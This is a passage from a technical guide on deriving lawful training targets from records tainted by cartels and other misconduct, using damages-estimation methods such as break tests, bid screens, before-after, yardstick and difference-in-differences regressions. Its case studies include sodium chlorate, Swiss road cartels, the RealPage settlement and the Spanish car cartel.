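Boswijk and colleagues applied the procedure to sodium chlorate, a chemical used to bleach paper pulp. In 2008, the European Commission fined four groups of producers a total of €79 million for fixing its price. The earliest cartel meeting the Commission had evidence of took place in Helsinki in September 1994. It dated the cartel's end to 9 February 2000, when one member denounced the cartel at a trade association meeting. The researchers had 156 monthly prices, from January 1993 to December 2005, paid by customers who accounted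 for almost half of European demand. Their equation included the price of electricity, labour costs, pulp production, production capacity and two past prices.

With two breaks and a 10% minimum distance, the search covers about 6,000 pairs of dates. It selected January 1995 and February 2002. The start date fits the documents, since participants at the Helsinki meeting had agreed on price increases for 1995. The end date is two years after the formal end date, and actual and but-for prices did not meet again until February 2003. Using the formal dates would therefore have put about three years of affected prices into the clean set.

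| | Formal dates | Estimated dates |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Sept 1994 – Feb 2000 | Jan 1995 – Feb 2002 |
| Immediate effect on price (α₂) | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Sum of coefficients on past prices | 0.895 | 0.755 |

The estimated dates imply a long-run effect of 0.029/(1 − 0.755), or about 12%. With the formal dates, the but-for price was 0.95% higher on average and the total damage about 28% lower. Most of the harm to a training set would come from the affected months after February 2000, which would keep their recorded prices as targets, rather than from the error of less than 1% in the but-for price.

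The evidence for the two breaks is weaker than the paper's text suggests. With the 10% minimum distance, the test statistic for two breaks was 27.3, well above the bootstrap threshold of 12.7. With a minimum of 15%, it was 8.4 or 10.1, depending on the version of the test, both below the threshold of 11.8. A test for a single break was not significant under either setting, with a statistic of 1.4, as expected when a price rises and later returns to its old level. The February 2002 date also rests mainly on the prices. Supply contracts of three to five years make a long after-effect plausible, but a break test cannot distinguish the end of a cartel from another event that the equation omits. Two of the three researchers had been expert witnesses for the company that brought the damages claim and supplied the data, and a longer period of effects favours claimants. Defendants use the same tests.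 Boswijk and colleagues cite a case in which the defence's economists found no significant break and accused the claimants of choosing a damages period to coincide with price declines.

The procedure also assumes that a cartel changes only the level of prices and not how costs affect them. It works only if the log includes at least one change of regime, because there is no break to detect if the cartel operated throughout.

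### Screens

A screen can work without a clean period in the same log, because it compares each record with patterns from known cases. Most screens for procurement use only the bids in a single tender. When a cartel chooses the winner in advance, the other members submit cover bids, which are deliberately too high to win. These often lie close together, so a popular screen looks for a low coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Bids of 100, 104, 105 and 107 have a coefficient of about 0.03, while bids of 100, 110, 118 and 132 have one of about 0.12.

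Wallimann and Sticher (2023), in *On suspicious tracks*, trained several models on such statistics. Their data, from three Swiss construction cartels including the one in Ticino, comprised 519 rigged tenders and 538 competitive ones. They fitted the models to three quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression classified 77.7% correctly, and a combination of several machine-learning methods classified 81.3% correctly. A single rule that flags tenders with a coefficient of variation below 0.053 classified 80% correctly.

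A screen that is 80% accurate is more useful for cleaning a training set than for investigating a firm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged and that the screen classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so more than four out of five flags are false, and a flag is very weak evidence against a firm. But removing the flagged tenders leaves only 10 rigged ones among the remaining 770. This reduces the tainted share from 5% to 1.3%, though it also discards a fifth of the clean data.

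The two users should also set the threshold differently. One of Wallimann and Sticher's models flags a tender when it puts the probability of a cartel above 50%. Raising the threshold to 70% reduced false alarms from about 19% to 8% with little change in overall accuracy, so the model must have missed more rigged tenders. An authority that wants to avoid accusing innocent firms may prefer the higher threshold, but a designer who has plenty of clean records should lower it.

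These error rates may not hold in another market. Wallimann and Sticher applied their models to 1,206 tenders of the Swiss Federal Railways, where nobody knows whether a cartel existed. The models flagged between 2.4% and 10.8% of the tenders, depending on the method and threshold, and Wallimann and Sticher concluded that there was no sign of a large cartel. One model had a false-alarm rate of about 19%. At that rate, it would have flagged some 230 railway tenders even without any cartel, but it flagged only 102 (8.5%). Honest bids for railway work evidently look different from honest bids for roads, and we don't know what share of rigged railway tenders the model would miss.

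### A cartel that mimicked competition

Some misconduct is hard to detect because the participants made it look normal. The Ticino cartel allocated contracts mainly by cost, favouring firms that were close to the site and had little other work. Members calculated their bids before each meeting and then adjusted them together. They had to be able to justify their cover bids from the official tender documents. Firms that broke the rules risked losing their supply of asphalt, most of which came from members' own plants.

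Imhof and colleagues examined 183 tenders (1,060 bids) from the cartel period and 40 tenders (229 bids) from the year after the cartel collapsed. Distance strongly predicted which firm would bid lowest, as it would under competition, while the time since a firm's last win had almost no effect once they allowed for costs. They then applied two standard tests, designed by the economists Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye, to pairs of firms. Under competition, an unusually high bid from one firm should not predict an unusually high bid from another once distance and workload are taken into account (conditional independence). Firms should also respond to costs in the same way, so two firms that swapped costs would swap bids (exchangeability).

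| Pairs of firms flagged | Cartel period | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (8%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |

All 103 pairs in the cartel period were colluding, so the tests missed 83% and 67% of them. The exchangeability test flagged a larger share of pairs after the cartel than during it. The later sample is small, but on these data the test did not help identify the tainted records.

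The cartel had raised prices by at least 45%, and by up to about 90% on some of the researchers' estimates. A model trained on these bids would learn a sensible relationship between distance and price, but its prices would be grossly inflated. A designer who checked only whether the model responded properly to costs would miss this. Comparing the bids with official estimates would not have revealed the problem either, because the engineers who prepared the estimates had come to treat cartel prices as normal. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the engineers' estimates.

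The failure was specific to tests based on costs. Imhof and colleagues say that simple screens of the distribution of bids would probably have detected anomalies, because the cartel had reproduced the order of competitive bids but not their spread. A cartel that knew about those screens could also spread out its cover bids. A log that passes every available test may therefore still contain misconduct, so a designer should not treat a clean screen as equivalent to evidence from documents or market structure that the firms were competing.

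### The RealPage judgment

A recent U.S. case has produced legally binding rules on which past data a company may use to train pricing models. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice sued it, alleging that competing landlords unlawfully shared confidential data through the software and used it to align their rents. The two sides settled in November 2025 without a trial. The Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that it is not an admission by any party.

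A federal court in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) appeared on 18 May, although its summary calls the approval preliminary. Law360's running case page, *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* (2024), lists a 19 May report that the judge had approved the deal. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) refers to the judgment as "entered" in a filing of 6 July.

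The judgment distinguishes training a model from running it to produce a recommendation. With narrow exceptions, the software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it runs. For training, the rules are:

- **Age:** Nonpublic data from other owners' properties must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease, meaning one still in effect.
- **Rents:** RealPage may use other owners' nonpublic rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal rent.
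- **Geography:** Models trained on such data may not identify effects more local than the whole country, or a state in the case of three existing models.
- **Retraining:** RealPage must retrain its models where necessary so that all their training data comply.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the time limits. Most American leases last twelve months, and only about 7% are longer. The judgment therefore treats leases in a database copy at least 16 months old as no longer active, so each one doesn't have to be checked. The department's guiding principle was that firms should not base prices on insight from their competitors' nonpublic data. The limits suit that purpose because old data reveal little about a rival's current plans, and state-wide data little about a local market.

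The 12-month minimum age for training data does not remove the effects of past misconduct. If landlords did inflate a rent in 2022, it remains inflated however old the record is. Renters who brought a separate lawsuit reached settlements covering leases between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement site. The settling companies deny wrongdoing in that case too, and Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a court had approved the agreement. A model trained in May 2026 under the 12-month rule could use data up to May 2025, and all of that data from 18 October 2018 onward would fall within the disputed period. The rule sets no maximum age, so these records remain eligible later.

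The limit on rents prevents some direct copying, but a model can also learn the effects of misconduct from tenants' behaviour. One of RealPage's models predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat. If competing landlords had all raised their rents, tenants would have had fewer cheap alternatives and applied more readily for expensive flats. A model trained on their applications could overestimate how many tenants would still apply at a high rent if landlords were competing.

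The department was stricter with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats and used RealPage's software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed judgment of July 2026 that would bar Willow Bridge's own pricing software from using any third party's nonpublic data, whatever its age, even for training. The software also could not pool data from the different owners whose buildings the company manages. Neither judgment stops a landlord's software from learning from that landlord's own past rents. This is consistent with a ban on sharing information, but those records are also tainted if the alleged conduct raised rents.

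## Building targets from the same actor's clean periods

Once a designer has separated clean records from tainted ones, an actor's behaviour in the clean periods is the most direct evidence of how it would have behaved lawfully in the tainted ones. Damages experts use this evidence in the before-after method. Imhof and colleagues, for example, estimated the damage from the Ticino road-building cartel by comparing tenders from the cartel years with later ones, after adjusting for other influences on price. They could not compare members with outsiders because all the bidders in their data had belonged to the cartel.

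### The procedure

To make training targets, a designer can follow the experts' procedure for most of the way:

1. Choose the clean periods, leaving out any stretch whose status is doubtful.
2. List the legitimate causes of the actor's behaviour, such as cost and demand, and exclude anything that the misconduct may itself have changed.
3. Fit a model that predicts the action from those causes in the clean periods.
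4. Enter the actual cost, demand and so on of each tainted record into the fitted model.
5. Use the prediction as the target for that record, in place of the recorded action.

The fifth step is an inference. An expert would instead subtract the prediction from the recorded price and add up the differences.

In the 100-week example, a model fitted to the clean weeks gives price = 10 + 2 × cost. At the cartel weeks' average cost of 6, it predicts a price of 22. The average price was 6 higher in the cartel weeks than in the clean weeks, of which 2 comes from cost and 4 from the cartel. An expert would report the 4, while a designer would use the predicted price for each cartel week as the target.

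This works only if cost varied during the clean weeks. If it had been exactly 5 throughout, every line through a price of 20 at that cost would fit perfectly, and nobody could tell which one gives the lawful price at a cost of 6. Even with some variation, predictions become less reliable further from the clean average. For a straight line fitted to n clean records, the standard error of the predicted average price at cost x is

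σ · √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/(n·s²))

where σ is the typical scatter of prices around the line, x̄ the average clean cost and s² its variance. With 60 clean weeks, a scatter of 1 and a variance of 0.72, the standard error is 0.13 at a cost of 5, 0.20 at a cost of 6 and 0.47 at a cost of 8. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the costs seen in the clean weeks, which those weeks cannot confirm.

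If the model predicts from last week's price, the designer has to feed each prediction into the next one instead of using the recorded prices. Suppose costs are constant, the lawful price is 5 + 0.75 × last week's price, which settles at 20, and the cartel charges 24. A prediction based on the recorded 24 is 23, which still contains three quarters of the overcharge. If the designer starts from the last clean price and rolls the predictions forward, they stay at 20. If last week's price is also a training input, each target has to be paired with the price it was computed from, so a target of 20 goes with an input of 20 and a target of 23 with an input of 24.

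### Two regression forms

The forecasting approach fits only the clean records. The dummy-variable approach fits all the records and adds an indicator, or "dummy", that is 1 for tainted records and 0 for clean ones. According to Cornerstone Research's *Surfacing Hidden Assumptions In Sample Prediction Method* (2025), plaintiffs in American price-fixing class actions usually include such a dummy.

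McCrary and Rubinfeld (2009), in *Measuring Benchmark Damages in Antitrust Litigation*, compare the two approaches using one equation:

Yₜ = α + β′Xₜ + θDₜ + γ′DₜXₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the price in period t, Xₜ stands for costs and other legitimate causes, Dₜ is the dummy and εₜ is a random error. The coefficient θ is the fixed amount the conspiracy adds to the price. The coefficients γ, called interactions, measure how much the conspiracy changes the effect of each cause, for example by making prices respond more strongly to cost. Setting Dₜ to 0 gives the estimated but-for price, α̂ + β̂′Xₜ, where hats mark estimates.

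Many experts use a simpler version with a single dummy and no interactions, which assumes that γ is zero. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated but-for price includes part of the misconduct. Suppose that the cartel in the 100-week example had charged 2 + 4 × cost, and that cost had a variance of 0.72 in both periods. The average cartel price would still be 26 and the average overcharge 4. But the single-dummy model fits one slope to both periods, which here is 2.8, the average of 2 and 4 weighted by the number of weeks. The estimated but-for price becomes 6 + 2.8 × cost, which is 22.8 at a cost of 6, and the estimated overcharge falls to 3.2. At a cost of 7 the target would be 1.6 too high, and at a cost of 4 it would be 0.8 too low.

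Inderst and Milde (2022), in *A Practical Review of Methods to Estimate Overcharges Using Linear Regression*, explain that this error disappears from the average overcharge only if the true interactions are zero or the legitimate causes have the same averages in the clean and tainted periods. But differences in those averages are the main reason for using a regression. Even if the averages were equal, the slope would still be wrong, and so would most of the individual training targets.

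### McCrary and Rubinfeld's comparison

With interactions for every cause, the dummy-variable approach gives exactly the same α̂ and β̂ as forecasting, and therefore the same but-for prices. The approaches differ in what they subtract those prices from. Forecasting uses the recorded price, while the interacted form uses the price that the equation predicts for the conspiracy. With Qₜ as the quantity sold, the two estimates of the total overcharge are:

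- forecasting: FC = Σ DₜQₜ(Yₜ − α̂ − β̂′Xₜ)
- interacted dummy: OC₁ = Σ DₜQₜ(θ̂ + γ̂′Xₜ)

McCrary and Rubinfeld prove three propositions about them:

1. The totals differ by the quantity-weighted sum of the residuals, which are the parts of the recorded prices that the equation does not explain: FC = OC₁ + Σ DₜQₜε̂ₜ.
2. If quantity is constant, the totals are identical, because the residuals in the conspiracy period add up to zero.
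3. If quantity is unrelated to the omitted influences on price during the conspiracy, both totals approach the same value as the data grow, but the forecasting total varies more from sample to sample.

They then tested the methods on simulated markets with 100 periods and a conspiracy starting in period 66. The lawful price is 10 + 2 × cost, as in the 100-week example, and the conspiracy adds 4. When γ is 1, the conspiracy also raises the amount each unit of cost adds to the price from 2 to 3. Cost follows a trend, so it often differs between the lawful and conspiracy periods. The table gives the average error in the total overcharge, in dollars, over at least 160,000 simulated datasets.

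| Simulated market | Interacted dummy | Single dummy | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant quantity, γ = 0 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Constant quantity, γ = 1 | 8.3 | 1,134.7 | 8.3 |
| Quantity varies independently of price, γ = 1 | 10.6 | 1,445.7 | 10.6 |
| Quantity falls when price rises, γ = 1 | −14.7 | 1,355.4 | −341.1 |

The standard errors are between 6 and 9 dollars, so the small figures are close to what chance would produce. Leaving out a real interaction causes an error of about 9% of the true overcharge. Forecasting is inaccurate only in the last market, by about 2%. Buyers there buy less when the price is unexpectedly high, so the high residuals get too little weight in the total.

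McCrary and Rubinfeld recommend the interacted form unless the expert is confident that the effects of the causes did not change. Their simulation supports this only where their equation describes the market correctly, because they generated the data from that equation. It does not test which method works better when the equation is wrong.

### The case for forecasting

Halbert White, Robert Marshall and Pauline Kennedy, economists at the consultancy Bates White, argued for forecasting in the American Bar Association's Economics Committee Newsletter (2006). They call the single-dummy method "almost always misleading", because firms usually respond differently to costs and demand when they collude. They accept that interaction terms can solve this problem, so their disagreement with McCrary and Rubinfeld is mainly about how to choose the variables.

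An expert who tries many variables on the whole dataset can stop at whichever result suits the client. For example, the price of an unrelated product may happen to rise faster during the cartel. If the expert includes it, the model will attribute to it much of the increase that the cartel caused. McCrary and Rubinfeld accept this point and add that enough irrelevant variables can reduce any damages estimate to zero. White and colleagues therefore choose variables using only the clean period. They hold out some clean records, fit the model to the rest, check how well it predicts the held-out ones, and repeat this with different records. A variable stays in the model only if it improves those predictions. They also suggest checking the finished model by rolling its predictions forward from before the cartel, which should match actual prices again once the market has recovered.

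McCrary and Rubinfeld reply that the clean period can be a poor guide in a fast-changing market. In their example, new technologies arrive every two years on average, with the rate increasing over time, and the conspiracy lasts four years. A model chosen and fitted on earlier data would underestimate the innovation that would have occurred without the conspiracy. As a compromise, they suggest that the expert select the variables using clean data and then estimate the interacted equation on all the data.

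Their results also assume that the legitimate causes are unrelated to the random error. Later theory and simulations relaxed that assumption and the assumption that the data's average and spread stay stable over time. This later work suggests that the advantages of the interacted form are less clear in those conditions and that forecasting may be more robust.

The approach can matter less than other modelling choices. *Estimating Overcharges in Antitrust Cases Using a Reduced-Form Approach* (Nieberding, 2006) applies both a single dummy variable and forecasting to an artificial dataset that mimics a real price-fixing case. The dataset has 84 periods, with a cartel in periods 45 to 64.

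| Model | Single dummy | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Current costs, demand and imports | 14.73% | 15.27% |
| Adding the previous price | 12.09% | 11.53% |
| Modelling price changes and gradual return to equilibrium | 19.11% | 18.69% |

The two approaches never differ by more than 0.6 percentage points, but how the model treats slow price adjustment changes the estimated overcharge by about 7 points. A designer should therefore compute the targets under several specifications, not just with both approaches. *Estimating Cartel Damages with Model Averaging Approaches* (Tsay, 2019) proposes averaging the predictions of several models as a robustness check. In its application, the averaged but-for prices lay between those from forecasting and those from a dummy variable.

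### Which form suits training targets

No study has compared these forms as sources of training data, so the following is an inference from the algebra. The dispute over forecasting and full interactions concerns the total overcharge, but a designer needs the but-for price for each record, which is the same in both. Forecasting is the better default because no tainted record can influence the target, even when the model is not a linear regression. By contrast, a neural network trained on all the records, with the regime as an extra input, shares many parameters between regimes. Its predictions for lawful conduct could therefore reflect some of the misconduct, much as the slope did in the single-dummy example.

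The interacted form is still useful for diagnosis, because its interactions indicate which responses changed during the misconduct. It can also handle causes that appear only in the tainted period, such as a feature the seller introduced while the cartel was running. Only the tainted records contain information on what that feature is worth, and an analyst who uses them has to assume that the cartel did not change the premium customers paid for it.

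Full interactions need a lot of data. In Inderst and Milde's example, a model with 15 causes would require 32 coefficients. Where records are scarce, they suggest dropping causes that probably matter little and keeping the most important interactions. For training, the harm from dropping an interaction depends on which records are scarce. If there are few clean records, the tainted ones will largely determine the shared slope.

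Inderst and Milde also show that the two approaches give overcharges for individual records that differ by exactly the residual, so the designer has two possible targets for each tainted record. In the original 100-week example, the cartel adds 4, so a week with a cost of 6 usually has a price of 26 and a but-for prediction of 22. If the seller charged 27 in one such week, subtracting the estimated overcharge of 4 from the recorded price gives a target of 23 instead. That is the better target if the customer paid the extra 1 for fast delivery, which the log does not mention. If the cartel had agreed a special increase for that week, the target should be 22.

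A linear model with cost as its only input would learn 10 + 2 × cost from either set of targets, because the residuals average zero and are unrelated to cost. A model with more inputs could learn either legitimate skill or more of the misconduct from the residuals. Inderst and Milde suggest looking for patterns in them. If they rise whenever a particular cost rises, for example, the members may have been using that cost as a signal to raise prices, and the designer should choose the but-for prediction.

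### Prices that stay high after a cartel

All of these methods depend on clean periods that show normal lawful behaviour. Periods after a cartel may fail this test even if the firms have stopped colluding. Harrington (2004), in *Post-Cartel Pricing During Litigation*, shows that the before-after method itself gives former members a reason to keep prices high. If an expert will use their current prices to estimate the but-for price, higher prices now mean a smaller estimated overcharge and lower damages. In simplified form, each firm maximises

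current profit − k · Q · [cartel price − w · (average price after) − (1 − w) · (average price before)]

where Q is the amount the firm sold per period during the cartel and w is the weight that the expert gives to later prices. The factor k reflects how long the cartel lasted compared with the litigation, and any multiple of the damages that the firm must pay. At the competitive price, current profit is at its maximum, so a small increase in price costs the firm almost nothing. The saving in damages grows in proportion to the increase. As long as w is above zero, each firm therefore gains by charging somewhat more than the competitive price, without any agreement.

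The two sellers from the earlier example can illustrate the size of the effect. Their competitive price is 25, and in the cartel each sold 45 units per period at a price of 55. Suppose that the cartel lasted six times as long as the litigation, that the expert gives equal weight to prices before and after, and that each seller pays single damages on its own sales. If one seller raises its price by 1, the average of the two prices rises by 0.5 and the estimated but-for price by 0.25. For each period of litigation, this saves the seller 0.25 × 45 × 6 = 67.5. Its best price now satisfies

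150 − 10p + 4r + 67.5 = 0

When both sellers reason this way, p equals r and both charge 36.25. The expert then estimates the but-for price at 30.6 instead of 25, and a designer who used only the later period would train the model to charge 36.25.

The effect is stronger after long cartels, because more sales are at stake, and weaker when there are many firms, because each has less influence on the average. In one set of Harrington's calculations, with fairly similar products, the price during litigation is 45% above the competitive level with two firms, 15% with four and 4% with eight.

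Harrington's main real-world example is graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use to melt scrap. The price was about $1.00 a pound before a cartel formed in 1992 and reached $1.56 shortly before the cartel was discovered in 1997. Two years after the cartel ended, the price was still $1.21. Of the input costs Harrington could check, only wages had risen appreciably, and not by enough to explain the difference. The gradual decline fits the theory, since the incentive to keep prices high should weaken as firms settle their cases. But most settlement dates were secret, so Harrington could not test whether prices fell after each settlement. The firms might also have kept avoiding competition without an explicit agreement, or the price before the cartel might have been unusually low.

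Leaving out the period just after a cartel is a common precaution. Harrington's later non-technical summary, *Post-Cartel Pricing during Litigation*, describes how B. Douglas Bernheim, the expert in the vitamins cartel case, excluded the first 12 months after the cartel in markets with three or more suppliers. For one vitamin with little other data, he excluded only three months. In markets with two suppliers, he used no post-cartel data, because two firms could more easily continue to collude tacitly. Harrington also warns experts not to exclude post-cartel data merely because the prices are high. A test for a structural break cannot settle whether to use the data. The data are suspect if there is no break when the cartel supposedly ended, but even if there is one, prices may have fallen and still be above the competitive level.

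Similar incentives could affect other logs. A bank accused of unlawfully rejecting loan applicants may expect investigators to compare its approval rates before and after the complaint. It then has a reason to keep rejecting people, so that its earlier decisions look normal. Individual loan officers may do the opposite. If they know that investigators will read every file, they may approve applicants they would normally reject for sound financial reasons, and a model trained on that period would learn their excessive caution about rejecting anyone. In both cases, the designer should set the start of the clean period by an event such as the end of the investigation, not by the approval rate.

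### Price wars before and after

A price war can push prices below the normal competitive level, as happened after a German cement cartel that lasted from 1997 to 2001. The Federal Cartel Office fined the six largest producers €660 million, based on a comparison of average prices during and after the cartel. Several firms appealed, and the court appointed an expert from the firm that later became E.CA Economics. The firm's *How to deal with price wars in cartel damages estimations* (2012) describes what the expert's team found.

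Confidential documents described "Operation Skunk", a campaign of low prices meant to eliminate the firm that had broken with the cartel. Prices fell below the long-run average cost of making cement, and some sales may have been below marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Ordinary cost and demand factors explained prices well in other periods but not in this one. The low prices were not a sample of independent competition, because they were partly a consequence of the cartel, punishing a member for leaving.

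The team kept the observations from the price war because dropping them all would have left little data from after the cartel. They added three variables to the regression, for a steady decline in prices after the raids, a constant low level lasting several months, and a steady recovery. Industry insiders said that prices recover more slowly than they fall, so the team assumed that the recovery took twice as long as the decline and checked the results with other lengths. The estimated overcharge was €4.87 to €5.10 a ton, or about 7–8%. The court accepted the estimate and reduced the fines to about €330 million. E.CA Economics attributes only part of the reduction to the price war. The court also allowed for sales that the firms had lost because of their higher prices and applied discounts for poor data quality.

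If a designer had treated the price war as normal competition, the target prices would have been too low. A model trained on them might sell below cost or even imitate an attempt to drive out a competitor. Overcorrection after a scandal can distort targets built from other logs in a similar way. For example, if an insurer's staff had wrongly refused valid claims and then approved nearly everything for six months, a model trained on those months would pay fraudulent claims too.

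Price wars can also come before a cartel, and may even be the reason firms form one. Harrington gives the example of citric acid, whose price fell from about 80 to 60 cents a pound in the 18 months before the producers began to collude and returned to 80 cents in the following 18 months. Part of that recovery might have happened without the cartel.

In a Chilean pharmacy cartel, the periods on either side of the coordinated price increases are unreliable sources of targets. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (Hao, 2026) traces the prices of 222 medicines at three chains that had about 92% of the market. Until September 2006, the chains offered short, regular discounts. They then persistently undercut each other, selling popular medicines below wholesale cost to attract customers who would also buy other things. In November 2007 a court banned an advertising campaign that compared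 prices, and in December the chains began to coordinate increases. After the competition authority requested information in March 2008, new increases slowed, but prices that had already risen mostly stayed high.

The estimated harm depends heavily on which clean period is used. Hao (2025), in *Equilibrium Transition from Loss-Leader Competition*, puts the cost to consumers over fourteen weeks at 3.4 billion pesos compared with the price war, but at 1.1 billion compared with 2006. The lower figure counts only medicines whose price rose above its 2006 level, so the two are not fully comparable. The price war is probably the worse source of targets, even though it is the most recent lawful period. Hao estimates that being among the cheapest chains raised the odds that a customer would buy a medicine there by 23% before the advertising ban and 6.4% after it, beyond the ordinary effect of the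 lower price. The chains would therefore have had less reason to sell below cost after the ban even if they had never colluded.

### Other changes between the periods

Analysts making a before-after comparison can mistake many other changes, such as the Chilean advertising ban, for effects of the misconduct. Such mistakes are more likely with long cartels, because costs, technology and customers can change a great deal while the cartel lasts. According to the studies Harrington cites, cartels last four to eight years on average, and between 12% and 37% last more than ten.

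White and colleagues recommend including a stand-in for any important cause that the expert cannot observe. For example, if a firm's own natural gas contracts are unavailable, a published gas price can replace them, provided that the cartel did not change the relationship between the two.

Sometimes the change affects how the actor responds to a cause. Inderst and Milde point out that firms may pass on more or less of their costs because competition among their customers has changed for reasons unrelated to the cartel. Forecasting attributes all such changes to the misconduct. With the interacted form, the analyst can decide which interactions to attribute to the misconduct. If none belong to it, Inderst and Milde take the coefficient on the dummy alone as the overcharge.

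That rule needs a further choice, because the coefficient measures the difference in price when every cause is zero. In the variant of the 100-week example with a cartel price of 2 + 4 × cost, the coefficient is 2 − 10 = −8, which would mean that the cartel lowered prices. Subtracting 5 from every cost before running the regression gives an overcharge of 2 from the same data, and subtracting 6 gives an overcharge of 4. The designer therefore has to use evidence from outside the regression, such as the terms of a new supply contract, to decide the cost level at which the lawful change in pricing began to matter.

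The people whose decisions are logged may change over time. Suppose a lender dismisses the loan officers who discriminated and hires less experienced ones. The later records are lawful, but they reflect the new officers' judgement. A model trained to reproduce them would avoid the discrimination but also lack much of the dismissed officers' skill in judging credit risk. If some of the dismissed officers also worked in an earlier clean period, the designer could fit a separate model to each such officer's records from that period.

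## Building targets from comparable actors or from a market model

If the misconduct lasted for the whole log, or if something else changed when it began, the actor's own clean records cannot supply reliable targets. A designer can instead base the targets on what a comparable, law-abiding actor did at the same time, which is the yardstick method. If there is no such actor, the designer can model the market and calculate what lawful sellers would charge.

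### Choosing and adjusting a yardstick

A yardstick for a cartelised market can be the same product in another place or a similar product in the same place. The CNMC advises experts to first compare the two markets on features including size, customers' incomes, cost structure, the number of competitors, barriers to entry, regulation and the way sellers set prices. The method needs data only from the period of the infringement, but a close enough match can be hard to find.

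A designer could adapt the method to training as follows:

1. Choose comparators by features that the misconduct did not affect, before looking at their prices.
2. Fit a model that predicts the comparators' actions from legitimate causes such as cost.
3. Enter the tainted actor's own costs and circumstances into that model.
4. Adjust for any known lawful difference, such as a better product.
5. Use the result as the target.

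The fourth step is the weak point. Suppose a seller in another region never joined a cartel and charges 13 plus twice its cost because customers there are richer. At a cost of 6, its pricing rule gives 25. The lawful price for the cartel member in the 100-week example is 22, so the target is 3 too high and the estimated overcharge is 1 instead of 4. A designer who doesn't know about the richer customers can't detect this error.

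### Difference-in-differences

If the tainted actor has some clean records, the designer can measure a lasting difference between the two actors without having to explain it. Let P₁ be the average price of the cartel member and P₂ that of the comparator, with A for the clean period and B for the cartel period. The difference-in-differences estimate of the overcharge is

(P₁ᴮ − P₁ᴬ) − (P₂ᴮ − P₂ᴬ)

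and the average target for the cartel period is P₁ᴬ + (P₂ᴮ − P₂ᴬ), which is the member's clean price plus the comparator's change.

| Average price | Weeks 1–60 (clean) | Weeks 61–100 (cartel) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel member | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Comparator | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| Difference | −3 | 1 | 4 |

The estimate of 4 is correct even without data on cost, because cost rose equally for both sellers and both responded to it in the same way. The target for a single week could be the comparator's price minus 3, but one-off changes in the comparator's price would then affect the targets. If the comparator held a sale in week 80, for example, the cartel member's target for that week would fall too. Subtracting 4 from each of the cartel member's recorded prices avoids this, but keeps anything else that was unusual about its price in a given week.

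*The Difference-in-Differences Approach to the Estimation of Cartel Damage* (Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric, 2019) gives an example in which prices rose after a cartel ended. The price in the cartel market went from €8 during the cartel to €10 afterwards, while the price in the comparator market went from €6 to €9. The gap between the markets shrank from €2 to €1, so the overcharge was €1. Comparing only the cartel market's prices during and after the cartel would imply that the cartel had lowered the price by €2.

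The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both prices would have changed by the same amount without the misconduct. Suppose the comparator's price rises by only 1 for each unit of cost, from 23 to 24. The estimated overcharge is then 5 and the target is 21, which is 1 too low.

Maier-Rigaud and Sudaric stress that no test can settle whether the parallel-trends assumption holds during the cartel. Analysts can check whether the gap between the markets was steady outside the cartel period, preferably both before and after it. Clean data from only one side of the cartel are weaker evidence, especially if the cartel was long. The target also depends on whether the trend is measured in euros or percentages. The comparator's price rose from 23 to 25 euros, an increase of 2 euros or 8.7%. Adding 2 euros to the member's clean price of 20 gives a target of 22, while adding 8.7% gives 21.7. Sellers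 who start from different prices cannot follow parallel trends in both units, so the designer has to choose one.

### The Spanish car cartel

Between February 2006 and August 2013, car distributors in Spain exchanged confidential figures on their sales, revenues and margins. The CNMC found that 21 of them had broken competition law. Their brands had about 91% of the market, which left few outsiders for comparison. Jiménez, García-Galindo and Ordóñez-de-Haro, in *Causal evidence of antitrust damages in the car manufacturers’ cartel in Spain*, published in 2026, therefore compared list prices in Spain with those of the same brands in 26 other European countries from 2000 to 2011. In simplified form, their equation is

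ln P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂C + β₃(S × C) + controls + u

P is the price before tax. S is 1 for a cartel brand's car in Spain, and C is 1 once that brand has joined the cartel. The controls include total car sales in the country, Spanish subsidies for replacing old cars, and the exact version of each model. The coefficient β₃ is the difference-in-differences estimate.

A comparison group was necessary because the average price of the cartel brands in Spain fell by 4.1% between the clean and cartel periods, partly because the mix of models changed. In the other countries it fell by 9.2%. With all the controls, Jiménez and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised Spanish prices by about 9.3%, with a range of 7.7% to 11.5% across four versions of their model. The preferred coefficient is 0.0929 on a logarithmic scale, which is more exactly an increase of 9.7%. The training target for a car listed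 at €20,000 would therefore be about €18,200.

In the years before each brand joined, prices in Spain and elsewhere did not differ significantly once the controls were included. Jiménez and colleagues also ran placebo tests, removing Spain and pretending that the cartel had operated in another country. Two countries showed no significant effect, while Germany showed a fall of 1.6%, significant at the 10% level. The researchers treat all three results as support. The German figure suggests that a country's prices can drift by a percent or two for unrelated reasons, but that is small compared with an effect of 9%.

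The estimate has other weaknesses. List prices leave out the discounts that buyers negotiated. The CNMC saw signs that the exchanges had begun as early as 2004, which would put tainted prices into the clean period. A potential claimant also funded the research project, although the study has not been used in court.

### Outsiders who raise their prices too

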